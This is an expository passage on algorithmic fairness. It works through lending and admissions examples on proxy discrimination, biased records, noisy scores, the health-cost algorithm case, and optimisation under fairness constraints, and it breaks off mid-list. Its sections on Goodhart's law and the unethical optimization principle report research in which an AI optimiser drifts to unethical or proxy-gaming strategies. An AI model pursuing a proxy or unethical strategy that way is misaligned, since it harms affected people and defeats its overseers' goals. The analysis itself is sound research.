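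In deliberate masking, an employer who wants to exclude a group hides that aim by selecting on an innocent-seeming feature that identifies its members, much as American lenders once refused to serve mainly black neighbourhoods. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that masking worried them less than unintended discrimination. Discrimination at work is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer has little reason to disguise it elaborately. Unintended proxies also raise profit, so ordinary optimisation finds them.

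Barocas and Selbst also describe Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon quit. The distance between home and work was one of its best predictors, but Evolv dropped it because residential segregation ties distance to race. Other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious level at which a feature's correlation with group becomes worrying. But a proxy starts to earn the decision maker money at a definite level of correlation, which depends on the payoffs.

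### What a proxy is worth to the lender

We can add a flag to the second loan example, where group data were worth 100 to the lender. The flag is "A" or "B" and matches the applicant's group with probability q, where q is at least one half. It carries no other information about repayment.

The lender approves all the strong applicants, as before. Of the 1,000 weak applicants, 500 have an A flag, and a share q of these really belong to A. Their average payoff is

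0.2q − 0.5(1 − q) = 0.7q − 0.5.

Approving weak applicants with an A flag is profitable only if q is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Below that level the lender refuses all weak applicants, as it did without the flag, and gains nothing from the proxy. Above it, the lender approves those with an A flag and gains 500 × (0.7q − 0.5). At q = 0.9 the gain is 65, because the lender earns 90 from 450 weak applicants from A and loses 25 on 50 from B. At q = 1 the lender recovers the full 100.

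The correlation between flag and group is 2q − 1 here, so the flag is worth nothing if that correlation is 0.43 or less. This threshold can differ for other lenders. If a default cost 3 instead of 4, group data would still be worth 100, but the blind lender would approve all the weak applicants without the flag and would use the flag to try to reject those from B. The flag would start to add to the lender's gain at q = 0.64, and at q = 0.7 it would be worth 16 instead of nothing.

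The flag's value also depends on which applicants it classifies correctly. A flag that is right about all strong applicants and half of weak ones is right 75% of the time but worth nothing, whereas a flag that is right about half of strong applicants and 90% of weak ones is right only 70% of the time but worth 65. In the first loan example, even a perfect proxy is worth nothing to an unconstrained lender, because group does not help to predict repayment. A proxy's correlation with group is therefore not enough to predict the gain. A proxy adds to the gain only if it separates people whose payoffs have opposite signs well enough to change a decision.

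### Group data used only in training

A group-blind lender that must satisfy demographic parity can also use proxies to do so. Lipton and colleagues examine methods that they call disparate learning processes. During training, these methods use data on each past applicant's group to find a rule with nearly equal approval rates across groups. The finished rule uses only the permitted features, so it is formally group-blind. It can shift approvals between groups only through features that differ between them, so it favours people whose features resemble those of the disadvantaged group.

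In the first loan example, a group-blind lender without a flag had to refuse everybody under parity, while a group-aware lender earned 300. With the same flag at q = 0.9, the best group-blind rule earns 282 by approving every strong applicant with a B flag and 41% of the strong applicants with an A flag. It approves all 60 strong applicants from A who have the wrong flag, but rejects about 18 of the 30 strong applicants from B who have the wrong flag, although parity is supposed to help their group.

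| Chance that the flag is right | Correlation with group | Second loan example, no parity: recovered of 100 | First loan example, with parity: recovered of 300 | Strong applicants in B refused under parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 218 | 82 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 30 | 257 | 43 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 65 | 282 | 18 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 300 | 0 |

A flag that is right 70% of the time gives one lender no gain and the other almost three quarters of the gain it would get from group data. Under parity, the lender uses the flag to choose among strong applicants, who are worth 0.5 in either group, so it loses no money when it lends to someone with the wrong flag. The errors harm applicants instead. With the 70% flag, 82 of the 300 strong applicants in B go without a loan.

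Lipton and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. They simulated 2,000 job candidates whose past hiring depended only on work experience. On average, women had about 5 years of experience and men 11, and women had longer hair. A published method for training under a parity constraint nearly equalised the hiring rates of men and women by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and hired some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have got them the job.

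Their next test used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at almost the same rate, so the researchers added discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The remaining features predicted sex poorly, with an AUC of 0.59. Under the constraint, the model newly rejected 43 people in the test half of the data. Five of them were women, and all five had features more typical of male applicants.

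The constraint also did little to equalize admission rates. Without it, the model admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate, and its strictest version raised this to 77.6%. Separate cut-offs for men and women reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and nearly 100% with a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. On four of five public datasets, separate cut-offs produced almost exactly equal rates and were no less accurate than the trained-in constraint. On the fifth, which concerns income, they raised the women's rate to 53% of the men's, while the constraint yielded 29%, slightly below an ordinary model's 31%.

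These experiments all tested a single method, which relies on an approximation and might perform worse than the best group-blind rule. A better method could narrow the difference but not reverse it, since a group-aware rule with the same approval rates is always at least as accurate. Group-aware rules also have a drawback, because the lender openly holds two groups to different standards. Lipton and colleagues reply that a blind rule built to imitate those standards is no less suspect, and that policymakers can at least see and debate explicit cut-offs.

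### Disparities that the outcomes do not contain

A blind model can also produce a gap between groups that is larger than the gap in the outcomes it predicts. Ashurst and colleagues call this introduced unfairness and measure it as

|difference between the groups' average predictions| − |difference between their average outcomes|.

A perfect predictor introduces no unfairness. In one of the paper's examples, a model uses applicants' degree subjects to predict who will pass a hiring test. Maths graduates pass 51% of the time and statistics graduates 49%. Among the applicants, 80% of the men but only 20% of the women studied maths, so the men's pass rate is 1.2 percentage points higher. If the model reports probabilities, its average predictions for men and women differ by the same amount. If it must predict either pass or fail, it is most accurate when it predicts that every maths graduate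 will pass and every statistics graduate will fail, which widens the gap to 60 points.

Ashurst and colleagues give a condition for this that one can check using only a diagram of causes and effects. Optimal prediction can require a model to introduce a disparity only if at least one of the model's inputs can depend on the protected attribute and still helps to predict the outcome once the other inputs are known. The applicant's degree meets both requirements. Conversely, for any diagram with such an input, some combination of probabilities and loss function makes every optimal model introduce a disparity. To see how often this happens, the researchers generated 1,000 random six-variable models that met the condition. With yes-or-no predictions, 20% introduced a disparity of more than 0.01. Because the models were random, this does not estimate the frequency among real lenders or employers.

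The condition is stricter when the model predicts a number and its loss is minimized by predicting the expected outcome, as with squared error. The incentive can then exist only if the protected attribute S is not an input and knowing S would improve the prediction. If S is an input, the best prediction for each person is E(Y | X, S), which averages to E(Y | S = s) within group s, so the gap in average predictions between groups equals the gap in average outcomes.

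A music course illustrates how withholding the attribute causes the problem. Half of each sex has high aptitude, and 95% of high-aptitude students pass the final test, compared with 5% of low-aptitude students, so men and women pass at the same rate. The model's only input is the result of an earlier test. All high-aptitude men pass that test, as do 90% of high-aptitude women and 5% of low-aptitude students of either sex. Without data on sex, the model's best prediction is a 90.5% chance of passing the final test for students who passed the early test and a 9.5% chance for those who failed it. Fewer women passed the early test, so their average prediction is about 4 percentage points below the men's.

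If the model uses the student's sex, its prediction for women who failed the test rises to about 14%, because some of them are able students whom the test missed. Its prediction for men who failed falls to 5%. The average prediction is then 50% for both sexes. The prediction for women who passed drops slightly, from 90.5% to 90.3%, and Ashurst and colleagues accept that these women may find this unfair.

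Withholding group data can also make the same score mean different things for different groups. Benger and Ligett (2025), in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that if the features only partly encode the attribute, it may be impossible to construct any score at which both groups have the same rate of good outcomes. This happens in the second loan example without the flag. Group A repays more often among both strong and weak applicants, and the groups have the same mix of the two, so at every group-blind score, A repays at a higher rate than B.

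Even so, group data do not always reduce disparities in yes-or-no decisions. If the music school admits everyone with a predicted chance above 50%, it admits exactly the people who passed the early test, whether or not it knows their sex, and the gap in admissions stays at 5 points. In the second loan example, group data create the disparity. The blind lender approves half of each group, while the group-aware lender approves all of A and half of B, although the groups' repayment rates are only 9 points apart. A flag that is right 90% of the time produces a gap of 40 points, with approval rates of 95% for A and 55% for B.

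### Measuring proxy capacity

Lenders commonly screen features for proxies by their correlation with a protected group. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, objects that an average measure can miss a feature that reveals group membership for only a few people. The paper instead looks for the most revealing part of a feature. It divides the feature's values into regions, finds the share of group members in each, and calls the feature a proxy if the largest share reaches a threshold T:

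T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

In this formula, π is the group's share of the population and B is the Bayes factor, the strength of evidence that the lender chooses. A region has a Bayes factor of 19 if group members are 19 times as likely as other people to fall in it. Fixing B requires equally strong evidence for large and small groups. A flat threshold of 95% would require a Bayes factor of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but 614 for a group that makes up 3%.

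Sharma tested the measure on simulated features with a known link to group. In one feature, group members were concentrated in a narrow range of values. They made up 91% of the most revealing region, yet the correlation was 0.02 and the AUC was 0.52, which would look harmless in an ordinary screen. For a value held by 1% of people, the share was 92%, the correlation was 0.19 and the AUC was 0.51.

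Local proxies matter to the lender's gain too. Suppose that in the second loan example, 100 of the weak applicants in A have a certificate that nobody else has. The correlation between certificate and group is only 0.23, but the lender can safely approve all 100 holders and gain 20. The lender gained nothing from the flag that was right 70% of the time, even though its correlation with group was higher, at 0.4.

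Proxy capacity still measures information about group, not the lender's gain. Sharma deliberately leaves out the outcome so that a feature's status does not depend on what the lender is predicting. With equal groups and B = 19, the flag in the second loan example counts as a proxy only from q = 0.95, where it already recovers 82.5 of the 100. The lender starts to profit at a Bayes factor of 2.5, the ratio of the loss on a weak applicant from B to the gain on a weak applicant from A. A feature that identified a handful of strong applicants in A would fail the test and be worth nothing.

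The test also examines one feature at a time, and Sharma notes that several features may each pass but still reveal group membership when combined. A lender can then recover the gain by combining proxies that are useless individually. For example, three flags that are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, produce no gain when used individually. If the lender has all three and approves weak applicants only when they all read "A", it gains about 28.

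Lenders usually delete the features they identify as proxies. Sharma proposes adjusting them instead, by adding a correction computed from the applicant's other features. In the simulations with highly predictive proxies, the adjusted feature passed the test and kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy that deletion would have lost. A second trial used Californian census data, in which very low educational attainment was a proxy for the racial category "some other race". It barely qualified as a proxy, even with B lowered to 3. Deleting it reduced the AUC for predicting high incomes from 0.896 to 0.887, and most adjusted versions avoided more than half of that loss. The evidence comes from simulations and public data, not from loan decisions. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lender that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

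### When hiding a proxy costs little

A decision maker can give up some proxies with almost no loss of utility. *Mind the Gap* (Zhou, 2023) studies programmes that can encourage people to accept a treatment but cannot compel them, such as a clinic that sends reminders. The value of encouraging someone is the effect on their chance of accepting the treatment, multiplied by the benefit they would get from the treatment. A clinic that maximises total value will therefore favour people who are easy to persuade. If one group lives further from the clinic and responds less often, it will get fewer reminders even if the treatment would help its members just as much.

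Zhou simulates a version of this in which both groups benefit equally and differ only in a feature, such as location, that affects how people respond. The budget is enough to encourage 30% of the population.

| Rule | Value | Gap in encouragement | Gap in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses every feature | 0.2159 | 12.3 points | 6.5 points |
| Ignores the response-only proxy | 0.2128 | 0.9 points | 3.3 points |

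Hiding the proxy lowers the value by only 1.4%. The groups' averages on this feature are four standard deviations apart, so one could guess a person's group from it correctly about 98% of the time. Zhou explains that hiding such a feature loses little value when it mainly indicates a person's group and does little to predict who within each group will respond.

These figures come from a stylised model whose parameters Zhou chose. The paper presents them as proof that the trade-off can be this favourable, not as an estimate of how favourable it usually is. A separate case study uses a real trial of text-message reminders for people in San Francisco who had to renew their food benefits. It finds that racial differences in the value of a reminder came mostly from differences in response, as in the simulation, but it does not estimate how much of the gain is lost when a proxy is hidden. Even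 in the simulation, blinding the rule nearly equalises the reminders but only halves the gap in treatment, because the group that responds less still accepts the treatment less often when it gets as many reminders. Zhou considers the gap in treatment the more natural target for fairness.

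## Optimising a biased or unfair objective

All the calculations of gain so far assume that the decision maker's records are accurate. If a lender's records understate how often one group repays, the rule that looks most profitable may not be, and a fairness constraint that seems to reduce profit can increase it.

### When the records understate one group

Suppose that in the first loan example, weak applicants in B have a true repayment probability of 0.86, but the data put it at 0.70, perhaps because a collection agency logs late payments as defaults more often in B's neighbourhoods. A loan to one of them is then worth 0.86 − 0.14 × 4 = +0.3 to the lender, instead of the −0.5 calculated from the data.

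| Rule | Profit on the recorded data | True profit |
|---|---|---|
| All strong applicants | 450 | 450 |
| Parity at 30% | 300 | 300 |
| Parity at 45% | 300 | 420 |
| Parity at 60% | 300 | 540 |
| All strong applicants and all weak ones in B | 100 | 660 |

At a common rate of 60%, the 300 extra loans to weak applicants in B actually bring in 90, so the lender earns 90 more than without the constraint. At 30%, the people who lose their loans are strong applicants in A. The records are right about them, so the lender actually loses 150. The lender gains only if the common rate exceeds about 49%, and the recorded data give no reason to choose the higher rates.

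The proof that the gain from unfairness cannot be negative still holds, because it covers only lenders that know the true payoffs. Such a lender would use the rule in the last row and earn 660. That rule also violates parity, but in B's favour, and the best parity rule earns 120 less. Parity at 60% therefore recovers 90 of the 210 that the bad data cost the lender.

The bad data also make group information look worthless to the lender, because weak applicants seem to repay at the same rate in both groups. In fact, the best group-blind rule approves everybody and earns 460, so group information is worth 200.

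Errors in the records do not always make parity profitable. If weak applicants in B really repaid with probability 0.78, the records would understate that probability by eight percentage points. But it would still be below the cut-off of 0.8, so parity at 60% would cost the lender 30.

### Equal opportunity as a correction for biased data

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out when a fairness constraint lets a learner recover the rule it would have found with clean data. They consider a disadvantaged group B whose good outcomes can be missing from the records or recorded as bad. The learner picks the rule with the fewest errors on these records.

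Suppose group A has 750 people and group B has 250, and half of each group looks promising. Success rates would be 80% for the promising people and 20% for the others. Someone then mislabels half the successes in B as failures. Among the 125 promising people in B, the records now show 50 successes and 75 failures, so an unconstrained learner rejects everyone in B.

Equal opportunity prevents this, because the learner can reject the promising people in B only if it also rejects those in A. Doing so would avoid 25 recorded errors in B but add 225 in A, so the learner accepts the promising people in both groups, which is the right rule. This rule still satisfies equal opportunity on the bad records, accepting 80% of the recorded successes in each group, because B's successes were mislabelled at random, regardless of their features.

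The correction works best when B is small and the features predict well. Blum and Stangl prove that, with unlimited data, equal opportunity recovers the right rule however severe the bias if B makes up at most a quarter of the population, the best prediction is wrong for fewer than a third of people, and some correctly labelled successes remain.

Equalised odds corrects for successes that are missing from the data, but not for successes recorded as failures. In the example, the right rule accepts 40% of the recorded failures in B and 20% of those in A, so it violates equalised odds.

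Demographic parity fails when successes are missing from the data. If every promising person would succeed and half of those in B are missing from the records, promising people make up half of A's records and a third of B's, so the right rule appears to violate parity. Blum and Stangl also reject parity for mislabelled data, but this seems too strong. Mislabelling removes nobody from the records, so in the example above the right rule still accepts half of each group, and a learner constrained by parity finds it, as does one constrained by equal opportunity.

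An analyst could instead give B's recorded successes more weight until their share matches A's. This corrects for either kind of bias alone but can fail when both occur. Suppose that 300 of 1,200 people in B would succeed, and the features identify them perfectly. If two thirds of the failures are missing from the records and half of the successes are mislabelled as failures, the records show 150 successes among 600 people. The share of successes is still a quarter, the same as in A, so the weights do not change. But half of the people who deserve acceptance now appear as failures, so the right rule makes as many errors on the recorded data as rejecting everyone in B.

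All of this assumes that the two groups truly succeed at the same rate. Blum and Stangl concede that this may often be unrealistic, but point to offences that different groups commit about equally often even though police arrest one group far more. The loan example doesn't meet the assumption, since 820 people in A and 872 in B would truly repay. If the lender imposed equal opportunity on the recorded data, it would refuse about 276 strong applicants in A, and the whole cost of 138 would be real.

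*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Mohit Sharma, 2023) extends the theorem to any distribution of the data and any class of rules. The extension still requires the most accurate rule on the true data to be fair and robust. Because that rule is fair, a decision maker whose utility is accuracy gains nothing from unfair rules on the true data.

### Selection when one group's scores are noisier

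A constraint can also improve decisions when the scores underrate neither group. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2021) studies an employer or college that must pick a fixed share of candidates from noisy estimates of their quality. The estimates are noisier for one group, perhaps because the interviewers have met fewer people from that group.

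Suppose a college admits 10% of all candidates, who come from two equally large groups, A and B. Quality follows the same normal distribution in both groups, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An entrance test measures quality exactly in group B but adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1.73 in group A.

| Whom the college admits | Share of A | Share of B | Average quality |
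|---|---|---|---|
| The highest scores, ignoring group | 17.1% | 2.9% | 0.96 |
| The top 10% of each group | 10% | 10% | 1.32 |
| The highest expected quality, given score and group | 2.9% | 17.1% | 1.44 |

A college that ignores group admits many people from A who were just lucky on the day. A college that accounts for the test's noise discounts high scores in A, as the employer in Phelps's model does, and admits mostly people from B. Average quality has a single peak as the share admitted from A varies. Under parity, that share lies between the shares under the other two policies, so average quality is higher than when the college ignores group and lower than when it accounts for noise.

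Emelianov and colleagues prove that this order holds at every admission rate except one half, where the three policies coincide. When the college admits fewer than half of the candidates, the best policy achieves at most 1/(1 − g) times the average quality under parity, where g is the noisier group's share of candidates. This ratio is below two if that group is a minority. Both results assume that the groups have the same distribution of quality and that the scores are right on average.

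The Rooney rule requires an employer to interview at least one candidate from an underrepresented group. Earlier work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that this rule can raise the quality of the interviewees if the employer undervalues that group strongly enough. When Emelianov and colleagues combine systematic bias with unequal noise, parity usually still helps a college that ignores applicants' groups. At some admission rates parity does harm, because the college's errors happen to push it towards the group that the best policy would favour.

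They also tested the policies on the 2009 results of an Indian engineering entrance exam, with about 385,000 candidates. They treated the real grades as true quality and added artificial noise, up to ten times as much for women as for men. When women's scores were much noisier, parity raised the average quality of a small intake by up to about 20%. With equal noise, parity lowered average quality by about 2%, because more men had very high grades.

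So parity looks like a gain to a college that ignores group membership and a loss to one that already uses it well. Emelianov and colleagues advise policymakers to find out which kind of decision maker they are dealing with before imposing parity.

### Health costs in place of health needs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the best-known real case of a biased outcome measure. American health systems used commercial software to help choose which patients with complex illnesses would get scarce places in extra-care programmes. The software ranked patients by their predicted medical costs.

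The researchers compared these scores with the actual health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Among patients the software classed as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

Cost was a poor measure of need because health systems spent less on Black patients, by an average of $1,801 a year according to Healthcare Dive. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* attributes the gap to unequal access to care. White patients are more likely to seek treatment, so they cost more to treat than equally sick patients from minorities. Even patients with equal costs did not have equal needs, because more of the spending on Black patients went on emergencies, such as complications of diabetes, according to Scientific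 American.

According to NIHCM, a health-care foundation, the researchers estimated the effect on selection by simulating swaps. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that an ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem, because the software predicted costs equally well for both races. The paper also tests a method for comparing possible outcome measures, such as total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. The method identified the least biased measure using 1,024 patient records, about 3% of those available.

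The software's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs and number of active chronic conditions, which cut the bias by 86% on one measure. They changed what the software predicted but did not constrain the selection rates. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original findings concern one algorithm at one academic medical centre, though the manufacturer's check makes it unlikely that the bias was limited to that centre.

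Whether a health system gained or lost by selecting patients by cost depends on the programme's purpose. If the programme was meant to help the sickest patients, this method wasted places on people who were less sick. If it was meant to reduce future bills, cost was close to the true objective, and selecting by health needs instead may have reduced the system's utility.

### Goodhart's law

Medical cost is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a decision maker optimises in place of what it wants. The usual warning about such measures is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, credit this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern and turn the law into a question about statistical dependence. They write

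M = G + ξ,

where G is the true goal, M is the measure and ξ is the error. Across all candidates, M and G may be closely correlated. But an optimiser picks the candidates with the highest M, and a candidate can have a high M because of a high G or because of a large error. Among the few at the top, the correlation may therefore vanish or turn negative.

How bad this gets depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. They become rare very quickly in a normal distribution but slowly in a power law, which is therefore called heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang first assume that the error is independent of the goal.

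| Goal | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection on the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps improving |
| Bounded | Exponential | The goal improves, then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law | The goal improves, then falls back to the average of all candidates |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | The measure becomes an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a much heavier tail | Measure and goal become negatively correlated at the top |

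The negative correlation comes from a property of power laws. If an error is at least x, the average amount by which it exceeds x is proportional to x. Candidates with a low G need a larger error to reach the selection threshold, so those that reach it tend to overshoot it by more. The highest values of M therefore belong disproportionately to candidates with a low G.

When the goal is bounded and errors follow a power law, even mild selection on the measure can do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

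Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. If goal and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, then for a high threshold m,

E(G | M > m) ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

Whenever the goal varies more than the error (a > b), the factor is positive and the goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter, although its correlation with the measure shrinks to zero among those selected. The paper calls this the benign case. But with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the factor is −0.25, so stricter selection lowers the goal even though both tails are light.

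Their second case combines an exponential goal with heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest where the goal is lowest. Optimising the measure then drives the goal to its minimum. The goal reaches that minimum faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of what one might expect from the independent case. So how error and goal depend on each other can matter as much as how heavy the tails are.

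For group disparities, the most useful part of this is the effect of selection when errors differ between groups. When the college that ignores group admits 10% of applicants, the average quality of its intake is 0.96, and about 86% of the intake comes from the group with the noisy test. If it admits only 1%, average quality rises to 1.21. This is benign by the standards of Goodhart's law, since the goal still improves. But the other group, which is just as able, almost disappears from the intake, and the college falls further behind a parity rule, which would reach an average quality of 2.00 when admitting 1%.

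The results on heavy tails apply less well to the lending examples. Each loan pays between −4 and 1, so no error in the lender's expected payoff can exceed 5. The lender also accepts everybody above a fixed cut-off instead of searching for the single best applicant. It makes the same mistake about every weak applicant in B, so the mistake does its full harm even when the lender doesn't select only extreme scores. The theory fits medical costs better, because a few patients have enormous bills and the programmes take only the patients with the highest scores.

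Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI cannot predict the point where further optimisation starts to do harm. A lender is in a better position, because it can approve some applicants its rule would refuse and see whether they repay.

### The unethical optimization principle

Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019), in *An Unethical Optimization Principle*, reach a related conclusion about searches over many strategies. An AI system, for example one that sets insurance prices, looks for the strategy with the highest apparent return. A small share η of the strategies are unethical, which they define in economic terms: if stakeholders found out, they might impose fines, boycotts or claims for compensation. The system doesn't know this. For each strategy s,

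T(s) = A(s) − C(s) + Q(s),

where T is the true return, A the apparent return, C the expected cost of the penalty and Q any other error. C is zero for ethical strategies. If the two kinds of strategy are equally good on average once penalties count, the unethical ones must look better before penalties. Their apparent returns also vary more, because the hidden costs vary.

Let p be the probability that the system picks an unethical strategy. Beale and colleagues compare its odds with those of a random choice:

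Υ = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)].

If 5% of the strategies are unethical and this odds ratio is 10, the system picks one of them about 35% of the time.

The odds ratio can grow as the search widens. Suppose that returns are normal, 10% of the strategies are unethical, and their returns have the same mean as the ethical ones but a 20% larger standard deviation. Among 1,000 strategies, the best of the 900 ethical ones lies on average about 3.2 ethical standard deviations above the mean, and the best of the 100 unethical ones about 3.0. Among a million strategies, the figures are about 4.8 and 5.3. The unethical strategies are outnumbered nine to one in both cases, but in a larger search the best strategy lies further from the mean, where their wider spread matters more and their smaller number matters less.

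Beale and colleagues simulated searches over 10,000 strategies, 10% of them unethical. They compared normally distributed returns with returns from a t distribution with 12 degrees of freedom, which has a heavier tail.

| Advantage of the unethical strategies | Chosen, normal returns | Chosen, heavier tail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Average return higher by 0.5 | 41% | 20% |
| 20% more spread | 54% | 34% |
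| Both | 87% | 50% |

As the number of strategies grows, the probability that the best one is unethical approaches 100% for normal returns if unethical strategies have either a higher average return or more spread. For power-law returns, the probability stays below 100%, and the odds ratio approaches (1 + γ)^ν, where γ is the extra spread and ν measures how light the tail is. With ν = 7, the limit is about 1.4 for 5% more spread and about 17 for 50% more. A higher average return doesn't change this limit, because the highest of many heavy-tailed returns is so far above the rest that adding a fixed amount to some of them hardly affects which strategy is best.

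Heavy tails increase the danger in Goodhart's law, but they reduce it here because Beale and colleagues give ethical and unethical strategies tails of the same weight. If the unethical strategies have the heavier tail, a large search will almost surely select one of them.

Several of the model's assumptions fail for unfair decision rules. Unfair rules are seldom a small minority, because a constraint such as exact parity excludes nearly every rule. In the first loan example, the lender can approve or refuse each of four kinds of applicant, which gives 16 simple rules. Only two satisfy parity, approving everyone and refusing everyone, so a rule chosen at random is unfair seven times out of eight.

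On the recorded data, the 14 unfair rules in the example have the same average profit as the two fair ones, −50. The unfair rules' profits vary far more, with a standard deviation of 280 compared with 50 for the fair rules. The unfair rules include both the best rule, which earns 450, and the worst, which approves only weak applicants and loses 550. These results support this part of the principle.

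The model also treats returns as independent draws, but two lending rules that differ on only a few applicants earn almost the same. Beale and colleagues recognise this and suggest estimating the effective number of independent strategies. Most importantly, when a lender knows its payoffs, luck doesn't determine which rule is best. If the same share of each group is worth approving, the best rule satisfies parity however many unfair rules the lender searches through. The principle is more relevant when a lender tests thousands of models on limited data, because part of the best model's apparent profit is then due to chance.

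The practical advice does not depend on these details. A regulator with little time should first inspect the strategies with the highest apparent returns, because an optimiser is most likely to adopt them. The regulator can then use the results to estimate roughly what share of all strategies is unethical. If 40% of the top strategies are unethical and the odds ratio is 10, the overall share is about 6%.

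### Value-of-information fairness

*Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* proposes to leave the rule unconstrained and correct the objective. It starts from the value of information, defined earlier as the extra utility from adding a variable to a decision maker's inputs, but applies it to hypothetical inputs. Someone first names the essential features F, which a decision maker could legitimately use even if they turned out to be strongly correlated with the protected attribute. The decision maker need not be able to observe them. A utility function U is then fair if the protected attribute S would add nothing to them:

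max E(U) over policies that use F and S = max E(U) over policies that use F alone.

Under such an objective, a decision maker who knew the essential features would have no reason to infer anyone's group, and so no reason to look for proxy features.

In the paper's main example, an employer sees only application material and wants as many satisfied customers as possible. An employee with quality of work Q who works W hours satisfies Q × W customers. The protected attribute is whether the applicant will take parental leave, and quality of work is the essential feature. Leave reduces hours, so even an employer who knew an applicant's quality could gain by predicting leave, which makes the objective unfair. According to the paper, optimising it is arguably incompatible with European law, which forbids less favourable treatment of workers who take such leave. Counterfactual fairness would not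 detect this problem, because future leave does not cause anything in the application.

The paper's remedy is to adjust the hours for leave. With D = 1 for a hire, the new utility is

D × Q × [W − E(W | S)],

which counts only the hours above or below the average for people with the same leave status.

Suppose two applicants want one job. The first satisfies 1 customer an hour and will work 1,200 hours because of leave. The second satisfies 0.8 an hour and will work 1,800 hours. The original objective favours the second, by 1,440 customers to 1,200. If hours depend only on leave, the adjusted objective gives both an expected value of zero, so it removes the incentive to predict leave but also any reason to prefer the better worker. Adding back the average hours of all applicants, here 1,500, fixes this by making the first applicant worth 1,500 customers and the second 1,200. The paper's general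 method guards against such side effects by choosing the fair utility function closest to the original. It needs a criterion like this because a constant utility function is always fair by the paper's definition.

The method also deals with biased outcome measures. In another example, a hospital hires medical staff to maximise their evaluation after the first year, which combines patients' recovery rates with the opinions of biased colleagues. Hiring would be unfair even if the hospital could predict the evaluation perfectly. When recovery rates are the essential feature, the corrected objective subtracts the part of the evaluation that comes from the colleagues' bias.

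A fair objective does not guarantee a fair rule. If an employer needs physically strong workers and knows only the applicants' hair length, the best rule under a fair objective uses hair length to guess their strength. According to the paper, this seems unfair, but no other rule based on the same data is likely to be better.

An obvious objection is that whoever chooses the essential features has already made the moral judgement. The paper's simulation of university admissions shows how much depends on this choice. The university has 50,000 places for 100,000 applicants and wants as many graduates as possible. This objective is already fair if graduation is the essential feature, but if the essential feature is the score on a mathematics test, the university must adjust its objective in favour of the minority.

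| Essential feature | Minority students admitted | Minority graduates | All graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduation | 11,057 | 5,067 | 25,670 |
| Test score | 13,114 | 5,461 | 25,573 |

The choice moves about 2,000 places between the groups. The paper favours the test score because, if the university lacked the applicants' résumé scores, the original objective would lead it to demand higher test scores from the minority, which seems unfair. The paper thus uses a judgement about the rule's fairness to choose the feature, although the feature is supposed to justify the rule.

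The same happens with the COMPAS data. The paper treats only the charge degree (felony or misdemeanour) as essential when predicting reoffending. It then penalises predictions of high risk for black defendants until race adds nothing beyond the charge degree. This lowers their average predicted risk from 0.56 to 0.44, close to the 0.43 for white defendants, and raises the average squared error from 0.205 to 0.215. Someone who considers the number of prior offences equally legitimate would generally arrive at a different penalty.

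The paper replies that rival definitions of fairness require similar choices, such as which causal paths from group to decision are acceptable. It also treats human intuition about concrete cases as the final test of any definition. Its method improves on an adjustable penalty because the choice of features determines the size of the correction, so critics know which judgement to dispute.

In the health-cost case, such a dispute would be over whether the essential feature is illness or future cost. If it is illness, the cost objective is unfair, because race helps to predict costs among equally sick patients. An insurer could answer that the programme exists to reduce future spending, so the essential feature is future cost and the objective is fair.

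## Estimating the gain, and what studies have measured

The lenders in the loan examples know every applicant's probability of repayment. A real lender has only records of past applications, so an analyst has to use those records to estimate the gain from unfairness. Even if every record is accurate, the estimate can be far off, often because the data include too few of the people for whom the decision would change.

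### From records to an estimate

The analyst first fixes the payoffs, the fairness constraint and the inputs that each rule may use, because the gain depends on all three. The calculation then runs as follows:

- Divide the records at random into one part for fitting models, one for setting thresholds and one for scoring.
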